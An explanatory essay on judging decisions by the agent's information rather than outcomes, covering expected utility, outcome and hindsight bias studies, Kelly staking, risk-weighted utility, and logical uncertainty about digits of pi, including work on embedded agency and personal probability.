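# Judging a decision by what the agent knew at the time: logical uncertainty and bad luck

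## Why a bad result does not settle whether a choice was rational

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, among options whose results they cannot be sure of. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Part of the subject is how to tell whether a choice that turned out badly was a mistake or only unlucky. The usual answer is to judge the choice by what the agent knew when it acted. This works well for coin tosses and weather, but much less well when the agent could have calculated the fact it was missing.

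### A good bet that loses

Suppose someone can bet on one toss of a fair coin, winning $150 on heads and losing $100 on tails. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the bet therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25, while declining has an expected value of zero. They take the bet, the coin lands tails, and they lose $100.

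The $25 is roughly the average gain per toss over a very large number of tosses, while any single toss brings either a gain of $150 or a loss of $100. Half the people who accept this offer can expect to lose. The person on the other side of the bet won $100 after accepting an expected value of −$25, so if either bettor made a bad decision, it was probably the winner.

The same bet can probably be rational for one person and irrational for another, because dollars only stand in for what each of them cares about. Decision theorists therefore usually work with expected utility, which weights the value the agent places on each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with a 1738 case from Daniel Bernoulli. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance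 of nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man does well to buy it, but a pauper does not, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to him than the next few thousand. Similarly, if losing $100 on the coin bet means missing the rent, and the bettor considers that twice as bad as winning $150 is good, the bet has negative expected utility and the bettor should have declined it, whichever way the coin fell.

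To judge whether a choice was rational, we also need to know how strongly the agent preferred one outcome to another, not just how the agent ranked them. In the Encyclopedia's main example, a walker who puts the probability of rain at 0.6 has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to the walker, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it, and that choice is correct even if it doesn't rain. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. For the coin bet, we assume from here on that $100 is a small sum to the bettor, so that utility is roughly proportional to dollars.

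Many decision theorists use credences in the sum, meaning the probabilities that an agent gives to claims. The Encyclopedia mentions two alternatives: objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. When a bettor knows that a coin is fair, all three probabilities of heads are one-half, which is one reason coin examples make the subject look easier than it is.

In expected utility theory, a choice is rational if no other option had a higher expected utility given the agent's credences and values, so whether it was rational does not depend on how it turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside whether the agent's beliefs were reasonable. A bettor who chose heads because he felt certain of it, for no reason, would count as rational. A judge who wants to assess more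 than whether the choice fitted the agent's beliefs therefore has to examine the beliefs too.

Not all philosophers accept expected utility as a complete account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, calls it the prevailing account but lists four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Some of the rival theories would count it as rational for a sufficiently risk-averse bettor to turn down the coin bet. But the dispute is about how to rank gambles before anyone knows the result, and it does not support ranking them by the result.

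### Why the outcome cannot be the standard

Declining would have left the bettor $100 better off, but that does not show that the bettor chose wrongly. Psychologists call the habit of judging decisions by their results outcome bias. Laying out the bet shows what is wrong with using results as the standard.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | +$150 | −$100 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

If the actual outcome were the standard, the right choice would always be the one that turned out better, which means taking the bet in the heads column and declining it in the tails column. Nobody can follow that advice, because the bettor does not know which column is the actual one when choosing. A theory of rational choice must, among other things, help someone who has to choose before seeing the coin.

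A second problem is that identical choices can get opposite verdicts under the outcome standard. Suppose two bettors with the same evidence, values and reasoning take the same bet on two separate coins, and one wins while the other loses. By the outcome standard, the winner chose rightly and the loser wrongly, even though they differed only in how their coins landed.

A defender of the outcome standard might answer that it was meant only to assess choices after the fact, not to give advice. Declining would have been the better option in that sense, but only because of how the coin fell. This doesn't help the bettor decide whether to accept the next offer on the same terms, and it doesn't identify any error in the bettor's thinking. Outcomes can be evidence of error. One lost toss is almost no evidence, but someone who loses forty "fair" tosses in a row should suspect the coin, and so should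 anyone judging the bettor's choices.

Judging a choice by its outcome is appropriate when the agent chooses under certainty. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) distinguishes an agent who knows the true state of the world, and should pick the option it considers best, from one who does not know and must weigh the possible states by their probability. Judging the losing bettor by the tails column applies the rule for certainty to someone who did not know how the coin would land.

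Bradley gives an example in which the right choice depends on the agent's information. A traveller can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, which has a value of −1 whatever the traffic, or take a bus, which has a value of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If the probability of heavy traffic is one-half, the bus has an expected value of −0.5 and is the better choice. Walking is better if that probability is above two-thirds. A second traveller, who has heard a credible report that puts it at 80%, should walk, since the bus now has an expected value of −1.4. Both travellers face the same road on the same morning, but different choices are right for them because they know different things. Decision theory therefore needs some notion of the agent's information, which Bradley counts among the givens of a decision problem, along with the agent's resources and often its standards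 for evaluating outcomes.

He also observes that reaching a judgement takes time and effort, and that no real agent could list every feature of the world that might be relevant to a choice. Every real agent is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time and computing power. These limits hardly matter in the coin bet, because thinking longer about what the bettor already knows would not reveal how the coin will land.

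### The same bet on a digit of pi

Instead of a coin toss, the bet could depend on a digit far out in the decimal expansion of pi, paying $150 if the digit is odd and costing $100 if it is even. The bettor has a program that would calculate the digit but has not run it. The person offering the bet has not run it either. This matters because anyone who had run it could offer the bet only when the bettor was sure to lose.

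One-half still looks like the sensible credence that the digit is odd. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of reasoning for AI safety, gives roughly 10% as the right probability that a very remote digit of pi is a 7. This is for a reasoner who has no information about that digit but has noticed, without proving it, that the ten digits appear about equally often. The five odd digits together therefore get about 50%, and the expected value is $25, as before. The bettor accepts, someone runs the program, the digit is even, and the bettor pays $100.

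The two bettors had different kinds of uncertainty, although their cases look alike. Nothing the first bettor knew implied that the coin would land tails, but the second bettor knew the definition of pi, which implies that the digit is even. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts of the world that reasoning alone could not settle. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a known program that one has not run.

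Poker involves both empirical and logical uncertainty. A player has empirical uncertainty about the opponent's cards, because no amount of thought will reveal them. The player has logical uncertainty if they know the rules but haven't worked out which hands the opponent could make from the possible cards. In Texas hold'em, once all five shared cards are on the table, a player who holds two cards has 45 left unseen, and the opponent's two could be any of 990 pairs. The player could count how many of those pairs beat their hand, but there is rarely time at the table, so they guess and use the guess to decide whether to call or fold. If they call and lose, the cause could be an unlucky deal or a wrong guess about the count, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

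MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical paper on logical uncertainty by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, says that most practical reasoning involves some of it. The poker player is one example, and so is anyone who has the full rules of a tax code, or all the figures for a budget, but has not yet done the sums. The announcement also says that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed at the time.

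Ordinary probability is harder to apply to mathematical facts than to coin flips. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki page on the rationality forum LessWrong, considers the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and agrees that the intuitive probability of its being odd is 0.5. It then points out that one of the two claims, that the digit is odd or that it is even, must be false, and that in standard logic a mathematical falsehood implies every statement, including that someone betting on the digit wins a billion dollars. A bettor who gives the false claim a probability of one-half could therefore value the bet at $500 million or more, which is absurd. A coin flip doesn't raise this problem, because "the coin lands heads" contradicts nothing the bettor knows, and a world in which it happened is much easier to imagine than one in which pi has different digits. The absurd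 valuation seems to come from combining everything that complete logical reasoning would derive from the false claim with a probability that only someone who had not done that reasoning could hold.

The different interpretations of probability, which gave the same answer for the coin, now give different ones. The objective chance that the digit is odd has always been zero. The bettor's own credence is one-half. The degree of belief that the evidence warrants depends on whether "the evidence" includes everything that follows from it, and philosophers disagree about that.

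### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give reasons to doubt that real agents should be held to the standard of an ideally rational bettor, who would have known the digit in the pi bet. They contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes through a screen and controls with a handset. He can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what every sequence of button presses would produce, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. They call an agent in Emmy's position an embedded agent.

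Emmy could be ignorant even if she had all the evidence. She could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of her universe, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. She would then be empirically certain but logically uncertain about almost everything. More computing power would reduce her logical uncertainty but not eliminate it, because a rich set of beliefs has more consequences than any finite memory can hold.

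Standard probability theory describes Alexei. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant write that "a Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs," where a Bayesian is a reasoner who holds and revises credences strictly by the rules of probability. The best-developed model of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

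If Alexei is offered the two bets, he takes the coin bet because he cannot foresee the toss, and if it loses he was unlucky. He declines the pi bet because he knows that the digit is even. By Alexei's standard, the bettor who accepted the pi bet made a mistake, but would have made none had the digit been odd, so the right choice is again whichever one won. Judging a choice by the agent's information was supposed to replace judging it by its result. But if we idealise that information, we still judge by the result when a bet depends on a fact that follows from what the agent knows.

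So someone who wants to judge a lost bet, without assuming that the bettor was Alexei, has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

1. If the missing fact was one about the world, was the gamble worth taking on the agent's credences and values?
2. If the missing fact followed from things the agent already knew, what should count as the agent's knowledge?
3. Should the agent have calculated for longer before it acted?
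4. How good were the probabilities it gave to mathematical claims it had not yet settled?
5. Is one decision enough to judge by, or does the judge need a record of many?
6. Which moment's knowledge counts, the moment of the choice or an earlier one?
7. How much can a verdict reached in this way establish about the agent?

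## Judging a lost gamble on an unknown fact about the world

If the missing fact was one about the world, someone who wants to judge a lost gamble can work through it in this order:

1. Fix the moment of choice.
2. List the options open to the agent at that moment, including declining and staking less.
3. List the evidence the agent then had.
4. Assign a probability and a utility to each possible outcome.
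5. Compare the expected utilities of the options.
6. Only then look at the result.

The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) give a medical example in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and the pain has forced him to stop work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man dies.

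The patient's death doesn't change the evidence available when the choice was made, which was the figures just given. If we count only years of life, the operation offered a 92% chance of 15 more years, or 13.8 on average, against 10 without it. Declining would have given more years on average only if the risk of death had exceeded one-third, and this leaves out the pain. Operating was therefore a good choice for most patients in his position. It would have been a bad one for a man who cared above all about living to see his daughter's wedding the following month, because it carried an 8% risk that he would miss it.

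The third step is often the hardest. Baron and Hershey sort information into what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the result, and should set it aside. But what only the decision maker knew can matter a great deal, since a physician may have noticed something about the patient and not recorded it.

### Positive expected money and ruin

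The coin bet, which pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails, has positive expected money but isn't worth taking at every stake. Suppose the bettor can repeat it at the same odds and stakes everything each time. Heads multiplies their wealth by 2.5 and tails leaves them with nothing, so after n rounds their expected wealth is 1.25ⁿ times the starting sum, but their chance of having any money left is 2⁻ⁿ. After ten rounds, expected wealth is about 9.3 times the starting sum, all of it from a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding about 9,500 times that sum.

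In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each toss, heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + 1.5f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series about half the tosses land each way, so a typical pair of tosses multiplies wealth by (1 + 1.5f)(1 − f), or 1 + 0.5f − 1.5f². Growth is fastest when f is one-sixth. At one-third the typical bettor only breaks even, and above one-third they lose money even though each bet is in their favour.

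| Stake each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 59 times the start | 7.7 times the start |
| One-third | about 3,000 times | unchanged |
| One-half | about 130,000 times | about one-eighth of 1% of the start |
| Everything | about 4.9 billion times | nothing |

None of this conflicts with expected utility theory. The Kelly stake maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, meaning that they value a doubling equally whether they start with $1,000 or $1 million. Such a person should accept a single $100 coin bet if they have more than $300, and refuse it if they have less. Accepting it with $250 would be a mistake, even though the expected gain is still $25.

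According to expected utility theory, someone who valued every dollar equally, no matter how many they had, should stake everything in every round of a favourable bet. That looks absurd, probably because hardly anyone values money that way. So when a bettor has gone broke on favourable odds, the judge should look first at the size of the stakes.

### Should the agent maximise expected utility at all?

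The fifth step assumes that the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes this in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that two people can agree on every probability and value every outcome alike, yet reasonably differ over how much weight to give the worst case relative to the best. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents each agent's attitude with a function r. The value of a gamble with two possible outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference in utility between the two, where p is the probability of the better one. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is smaller than p.

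For example, if r(p) = 0.1p + 0.9p², then r(0.5) = 0.275. With utility proportional to dollars, the coin bet is worth −100 + 0.275 × 250 = −$31.25, so the agent should decline it.

The case for such theories rests partly on preferences that are inconsistent with expected utility theory. Many people would rather have $200 for certain than an 80% chance of $300, but would rather have a 20% chance of $300 than a 25% chance of $200. The second pair of options is the first with every probability divided by four, so under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $200 in the first pair must also prefer the chance of $200 in the second. The cautious agent above can hold both preferences, because it values the 80% chance of $300 at only $196.80, but values the 20% chance of $300 at $16.80 and the 25% chance of $200 at $16.25.

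Baron and Hershey found signs of the same pattern when they asked people to rate other people's choices among these options. In four comparisons, 48 of the 58 conflicts with expected utility theory were in this direction. This suggests that Buchak is describing something people care about rather than a rare mistake, though it doesn't show that the pattern is rational.

Defenders of expected utility reply that such an agent cannot stick to a plan. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of winning a preliminary lottery, and winning gives them a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Before the lottery, the agent plans to gamble on the $300, because the overall choice is between a 20% chance of $300 and a 25% chance of $200. If they win the lottery, they take the certain $200 instead. They always knew they might win and have learned nothing new about the $300 gamble, yet they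 drop the plan, and beforehand they would have paid a small fee to prevent themselves from doing so. A maximiser of expected utility never has this problem. Defenders of Buchak's view can answer that an agent who foresees the change of mind can allow for it or resolve to keep to the plan.

A second reply is that the utilities can account for caution. Walking away with nothing after turning down a certain $200 hurts more than never having had the chance, and if that extra hurt is part of the outcome, the two preferences no longer conflict. But if the judge can redescribe outcomes freely, almost any choice becomes rational.

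The planning problem is a real objection to risk-weighted theories, but a weak reason to call someone irrational for turning down one coin bet. The disagreement also matters less for a series of small bets. With 100 coin bets at $100 each, the expected gain is $2,500 and the chance of losing money overall is under 2%, so even quite cautious agents should accept the series if they can cover the losses along the way.

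### Whose probabilities count

The fourth step requires probabilities, and it matters whose they are. *Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau, 1997) describes Betty, who has ordinary beliefs about ordinary coins, except that she gives heads a credence of 0.9. She will risk large sums to win small ones by betting on heads.

Suppose Betty risks $500 to win $100 if a coin lands heads, and her credence in heads is 0.9. The bet then has an expected value of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 by her own credence, so she maximises her expected utility by accepting, which makes her what Beebee and Papineau call subjectively rational. But everything she knows about coins supports a credence of one-half, which gives the bet an expected value of −$200. She need not hold a false belief, since she may have no opinion about the coin's objective probability of landing heads. Her choice fitted her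 credences, but her credences did not fit her evidence, and this remains true even if the coin lands heads and she collects $100.

Betty would also accept the original coin bet. That would be the right choice, even though she would estimate its expected value at $125 instead of $25. A judge who looked only at her choice would miss this error, which affects what she chooses when the terms get worse.

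A bet can be reasonable even when the probability that physically governs its result gives it a negative expected value. Beebee and Papineau give a good example. A machine makes one of two devices at random, with equal probability. Device A prints "heads" with probability 0.8 and device B with probability 0.2. Someone who knows this, but not which device they have, is offered a bet that wins £2 if the device prints "heads" and loses £1 if it doesn't. For them the probability of "heads" is one-half, which makes the bet worth 50p, so they accept. The device is in fact a B, and someone who knew that would value the bet at −40p.

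Beebee and Papineau compare the bettor with Dorinda, who takes the same bet on a device that she knows to have a probability of exactly one-half. Neither has any reason to prefer the other's bet. Dorinda's device may be about to print "tails", and the first bettor's may be a B, but neither possibility makes it a mistake to accept the bet. Condemning the first bettor because the device was a B means judging them by something they didn't know, which is the same mistake as judging them by the outcome.

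They propose that an agent should act on the objective probability of the outcome, relative to what the agent knows about the set-up. For coins and devices, this is the same as the probability the evidence supports. But they say they are asking which credences are right to act on, and they leave aside which ones the agent's information supports. In their sense, a smoker who wants to avoid cancer is correct to quit, even if the smoker has never heard of the link. That is good advice, but it would be harsh to call such a smoker irrational for continuing. For judging the agent, the better standard is the probability that the agent's evidence supported.

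Sometimes no standard yields a definite credence. Beebee and Papineau imagine a black box about which the agent knows only that it makes coins. They doubt that any law governs how often coins from such boxes land heads, and conclude that no credence in heads is objectively correct. In such a case, a judge can at most rule out credences that nothing supports.

The offer of a bet can be evidence too. Beebee and Papineau quote a Damon Runyon character whose father warns him about strangers with a sealed pack of cards. If one of them offers to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear, the son should refuse, because he would surely lose. Someone who loses to a hustler on a "fair" coin may have calculated the odds correctly but ignored the evidence in the hustler's offer.

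### What knowing the result does to a judge

Someone judging a lost gamble nearly always knows that it lost. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing the outcome affects the probabilities people assign. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Each of four other groups read that a different outcome had really happened. All the students then gave a probability for each outcome in light of the passage.

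In one version, students who had not heard the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave more weight than those told of a Gurkha victory to the detail that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

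In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who hadn't known it. In a third, 94 students had to guess what other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Those who had read a result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. This task is very close to that of the judge, who has to work out how things looked to someone else before the event.

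Later findings are more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. One from 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two from 2024 and 2025 failed. People may also be able to correct for the bias when asked. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 58.85% when told to judge with hindsight. When then told to judge as if without it, they gave 49.22%, roughly the figure expected from judgement without hindsight. Fischhoff's students hardly lowered their estimates. A judge should probably try to correct for hindsight without relying on the correction, and should write down probabilities before learning the result where possible.

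Hindsight bias affects the fourth step by distorting the probabilities. Baron and Hershey tested whether the result also affects the verdict when the probabilities are fixed, which is called outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Four of these concerned the heart operation, always with the same 8% risk. The physician made the decision in two cases and the patient in the other two, and in each pair the operation succeeded once and failed once. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although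 those seven had also shown the bias.

Their third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the decision maker knew more than the odds. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

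In the fifth experiment, students judged a partner more harshly for the more sensible choice. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 for each. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other, the mystery deck, was unknown. In two of the four versions, the partner tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is more sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, than after a red one. Even so, when the partner won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. When the partner lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

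These were small samples, but the main finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision to operate averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original, although the two designs are not strictly comparable. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher. Most of the others said that it should count. The students in Pennsylvania had seemed to lapse from a standard they accepted, but outcome bias in this sample was mostly not such a lapse, because many participants appear not to hold that standard.

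### When a loss is evidence of bad reasoning

A judge can sometimes learn from results. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, when the judge has no better way to find out. Fischhoff notes that some of the change he measured could be learning. A judge who knew of four earlier wars just like the one in the passage, two of them won by the Gurkhas, would be right to raise an initial estimate of 50% after hearing of a third Gurkha victory.

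In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman goes further and argues that an outcome can be evidence about the agent's reasoning even when the judge knows exactly what evidence the agent had. He imagines a basketball fan who has read everything about whether a star player will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. The fan concludes that the evidence favours Cleveland, but the player picks Miami. Bronfman thinks this gives the fan some reason to doubt that the evidence favoured Cleveland.

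Bronfman's argument starts from how we treat experts. Someone unsure how to read a set of laws should be more confident that a ruling is legal if they assume that a good lawyer with the same texts thinks so. Ideal reasoning deserves at least as much trust as the lawyer's. So the fan should expect a Cleveland win more strongly assuming the evidence really supports one than assuming it doesn't. In science, if a hypothesis makes an outcome more likely and the outcome doesn't occur, that counts against the hypothesis. Bronfman sees no reason to exempt hypotheses about what it was rational to believe.

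An obvious objection is that good evidence is sometimes misleading, so the fan can attribute the surprise to bad luck. Bronfman answers with an example of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks one, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. A fair coin can produce that result, and an observer who began almost certain that the coin was fair may still think so, but the ten heads are evidence that it isn't.

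Another objection is that it is unfair to criticise people on the basis of something they could not have known. Bronfman agrees that it would be unfair for a critic to say "you should have reasoned better" without mentioning that they have seen the result, because the critic never faced the same test. But an unfair criticism can still be correct, and the critic can put it more modestly by admitting that they might have reasoned the same way.

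Bronfman doesn't say how strong this evidence is, but we can use Bayes' rule to work it out for an example. Suppose a bettor used either a good method, which wins 60% of its bets, or a poor one, which wins 40%, and the judge thinks the two equally likely. If the bettor loses once, the probability that they used the good method falls only slightly, from 50% to 40%, because the good method loses 40% of the time and the poor one 60%, and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4.

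Over ten independent bets, each win multiplies the odds on the good method by 1.5 and each loss divides them by 1.5. With three wins and seven losses, there are four more losses than wins, so the odds fall from 1 to (2/3)⁴, about 0.2, and the probability of the good method is about 16%.

How much a loss should change a judge's view of the method depends heavily on how confident the judge was beforehand. A judge who has gone through the reasoning and is 95% sure that the method was good should still be about 93% sure after one loss. A judge who can inspect the evidence and the reasoning should therefore give a single result little weight, while a judge who sees only the result has to rely on it more.

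The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the two methods' success rates differ. *Lawful Uncertainty*, an essay on probability from Read the Sequences that quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes people predicting whether the next card will be blue or red when 70% are blue and the order is random. Predicting blue every time is right on 70% of the cards. People tend to mix their predictions in roughly the proportions they see, and someone who says blue 70% of the time and red 30% of the time is right on only 58%. The best possible method is therefore wrong on 30% of the cards, and on each of those, someone who happened to say red does better. If a person is equally likely to be using either method, one wrong prediction lowers the probability that they are using the better one from 50% to about 42%.

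Bronfman allows exceptions to the argument. Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship all have the same evidence about whether a liferaft will reach the shore. If the evidence supports confidence, most of them will climb in, and the extra weight makes the raft a little less likely to arrive. Assuming that confidence is rational might then make success less likely, in which case the argument would not apply. He also leaves room for claims so basic that we should be certain what it is rational to believe about them. No outcome can change the mind of a judge who has no doubt about what the evidence supported.

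This is why his argument does not excuse the people in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment. They knew the probabilities, and so did the man who chose, so they could learn nothing about his thinking from the result. Likewise, if everyone in the coin bet knows that the coin is fair, good and poor reasoners both win half their bets on heads on average, so a loss doesn't change the odds that a bettor is a good reasoner. About one bettor in six will lose seven or more of ten such bets, and even that many losses are no evidence of a mistake.

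## Saying what the agent knew when the answer could have been calculated

The digit that lost the pi bet follows from the definition of pi, which the bettor knew. To call the loss bad luck, a judge therefore has to explain why the bettor doesn't count as having known the digit. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such an explanation.

### Why coherent probabilities leave no room for bad luck

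Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, one of which is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. In that case, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

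Doubting arithmetic doesn't help much. The axioms of arithmetic, with the definition of pi, imply that the digit in our example is even, so a bettor who is 99% sure of the axioms must be at least 99% sure that the digit is even. The bettor could give "odd" a credence of one-half only if they thought the axioms were no more likely to be true than false.

For a coherent bettor who is certain of arithmetic, the pi bet is therefore worth 0 × $150 − 1 × $100 = −$100. If the digit had been odd, the bet would have been worth $150, so it is never worth $25. Anyone who accepts a losing bet or declines a winning one has made an error.

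The same problem can arise with the coin. Suppose the bettor's phone has filmed the coin leaving the thumb in enough detail that the laws of mechanics imply tails, and the bettor knows those laws. A coherent bettor with that film would be certain of tails, so accepting the bet would be an error too, even though nobody could do the calculation before the coin landed. If the world is deterministic and the agent has a full description of it, every loss counts as an error in the same way. Alexei, the video-game player Demski and Garrabrant imagine, can be unlucky only because he may not know which game he is playing.

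*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) identifies two main arguments for requiring credences to be coherent. The Dutch book argument holds that credences are irrational if they require someone to accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world. A bettor who gives "odd" a credence of one-half should be willing to pay 49 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is odd. Since the digit is even in every logically possible world, that purchase loses money in all of them. The other argument concerns accuracy. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, a credence of one-half in "odd" has an error of 0.25 in every logically possible world, while a credence of zero has no error in any of them.

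Bruno de Finetti, one of the originators of the Dutch book argument, wrote in a 1974 preface that we may be uncertain about something we could learn by computation "but for which we are not willing or able to make the effort" (quoted in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*). Taken literally, however, his own argument implies that this uncertainty is irrational because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

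### Hacking's remedy

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. He began with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize.

Hacking noticed that the Dutch book argument depends on which possible worlds we include. Pettigrew shows this by starting with the smallest set and enlarging it. If only the actual world counts, anyone who picks the option that turns out worse is irrational, which is the outcome standard again. If we add every world that is possible given the true nature of things, someone who had never heard that Stokely Carmichael changed his name to Kwame Ture would be irrational for betting that they were two people, because no such world has one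 without the other. Even if we add every logically possible world, the pi bettor is still irrational. In each case we would be criticising the person for missing something they were in no position to see.

Hacking therefore included every world that is personally possible, meaning every world the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. The pi bettor has not ruled out either the worlds where the digit is odd or the worlds where it is even. The bet wins in some of these worlds, so as far as the bettor knows, accepting it does not guarantee a loss.

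Some of these worlds are logically impossible. Pettigrew's example is a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. He does not try to settle what such a world is, and needs only that each world makes every claim the person has a credence in either true or false. This approach also avoids the absurd valuation in LessWrong's example, where a false claim about pi implied that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bettor who has read the terms has ruled out any world in which the bet pays a billion, and doesn't have to accept everything that "the digit is odd" would imply in standard logic.

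Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Personal Probabilism. It requires that there be some way to divide a total weight of 1 among the person's personally possible worlds so that their credence in each claim equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. He illustrates it with three claims, A, B and C, where C is the claim "A or B". Someone who hasn't noticed how they are related has eight personally possible worlds, one for each combination of true and false.

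| What the person has worked out | Worlds left | Credences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the claims are related | 8 | Any |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C at least as high as A and as B, and no higher than their sum |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | C equal to the sum of A and B |

A person has to obey an ordinary law of probability only once they see why it applies, so they become subject to more of these laws as they see more of the logic.

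The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worried that a norm like this is empty, because for any claim, somebody might not have ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the norm can still constrain each individual. He has proved certain laws of logic many times while teaching, so he would be irrational to doubt them, although a first-year student might not be. Likewise, a bettor who has run the program and seen an even digit has no personally possible world left in which the bet wins, so accepting it would be irrational.

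The norm gives less guidance before the program runs. If both "odd" and "even" are open, it allows any credence in "odd" from 0 to 1. Someone who felt 90% sure of "odd" for no reason would satisfy it as well as someone whose credence was one-half. Hacking's remedy explains why the pi bettor need not have been irrational, but not why one-half was the sensible credence.

### Learning a logical fact

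Hacking's proposal mainly concerned credences at a single time. Pettigrew adds an account of how to revise them, which we need to judge someone who calculates for a while and then bets.

In the simplest case, the person already has a credence in the claim they learn. The bettor gives "odd" a credence of one-half, runs the program, and lowers that credence to zero. Pettigrew says they should conditionalise on the new fact, just as they would on an observation. This means removing the worlds where the fact is false and rescaling their credences in the rest.

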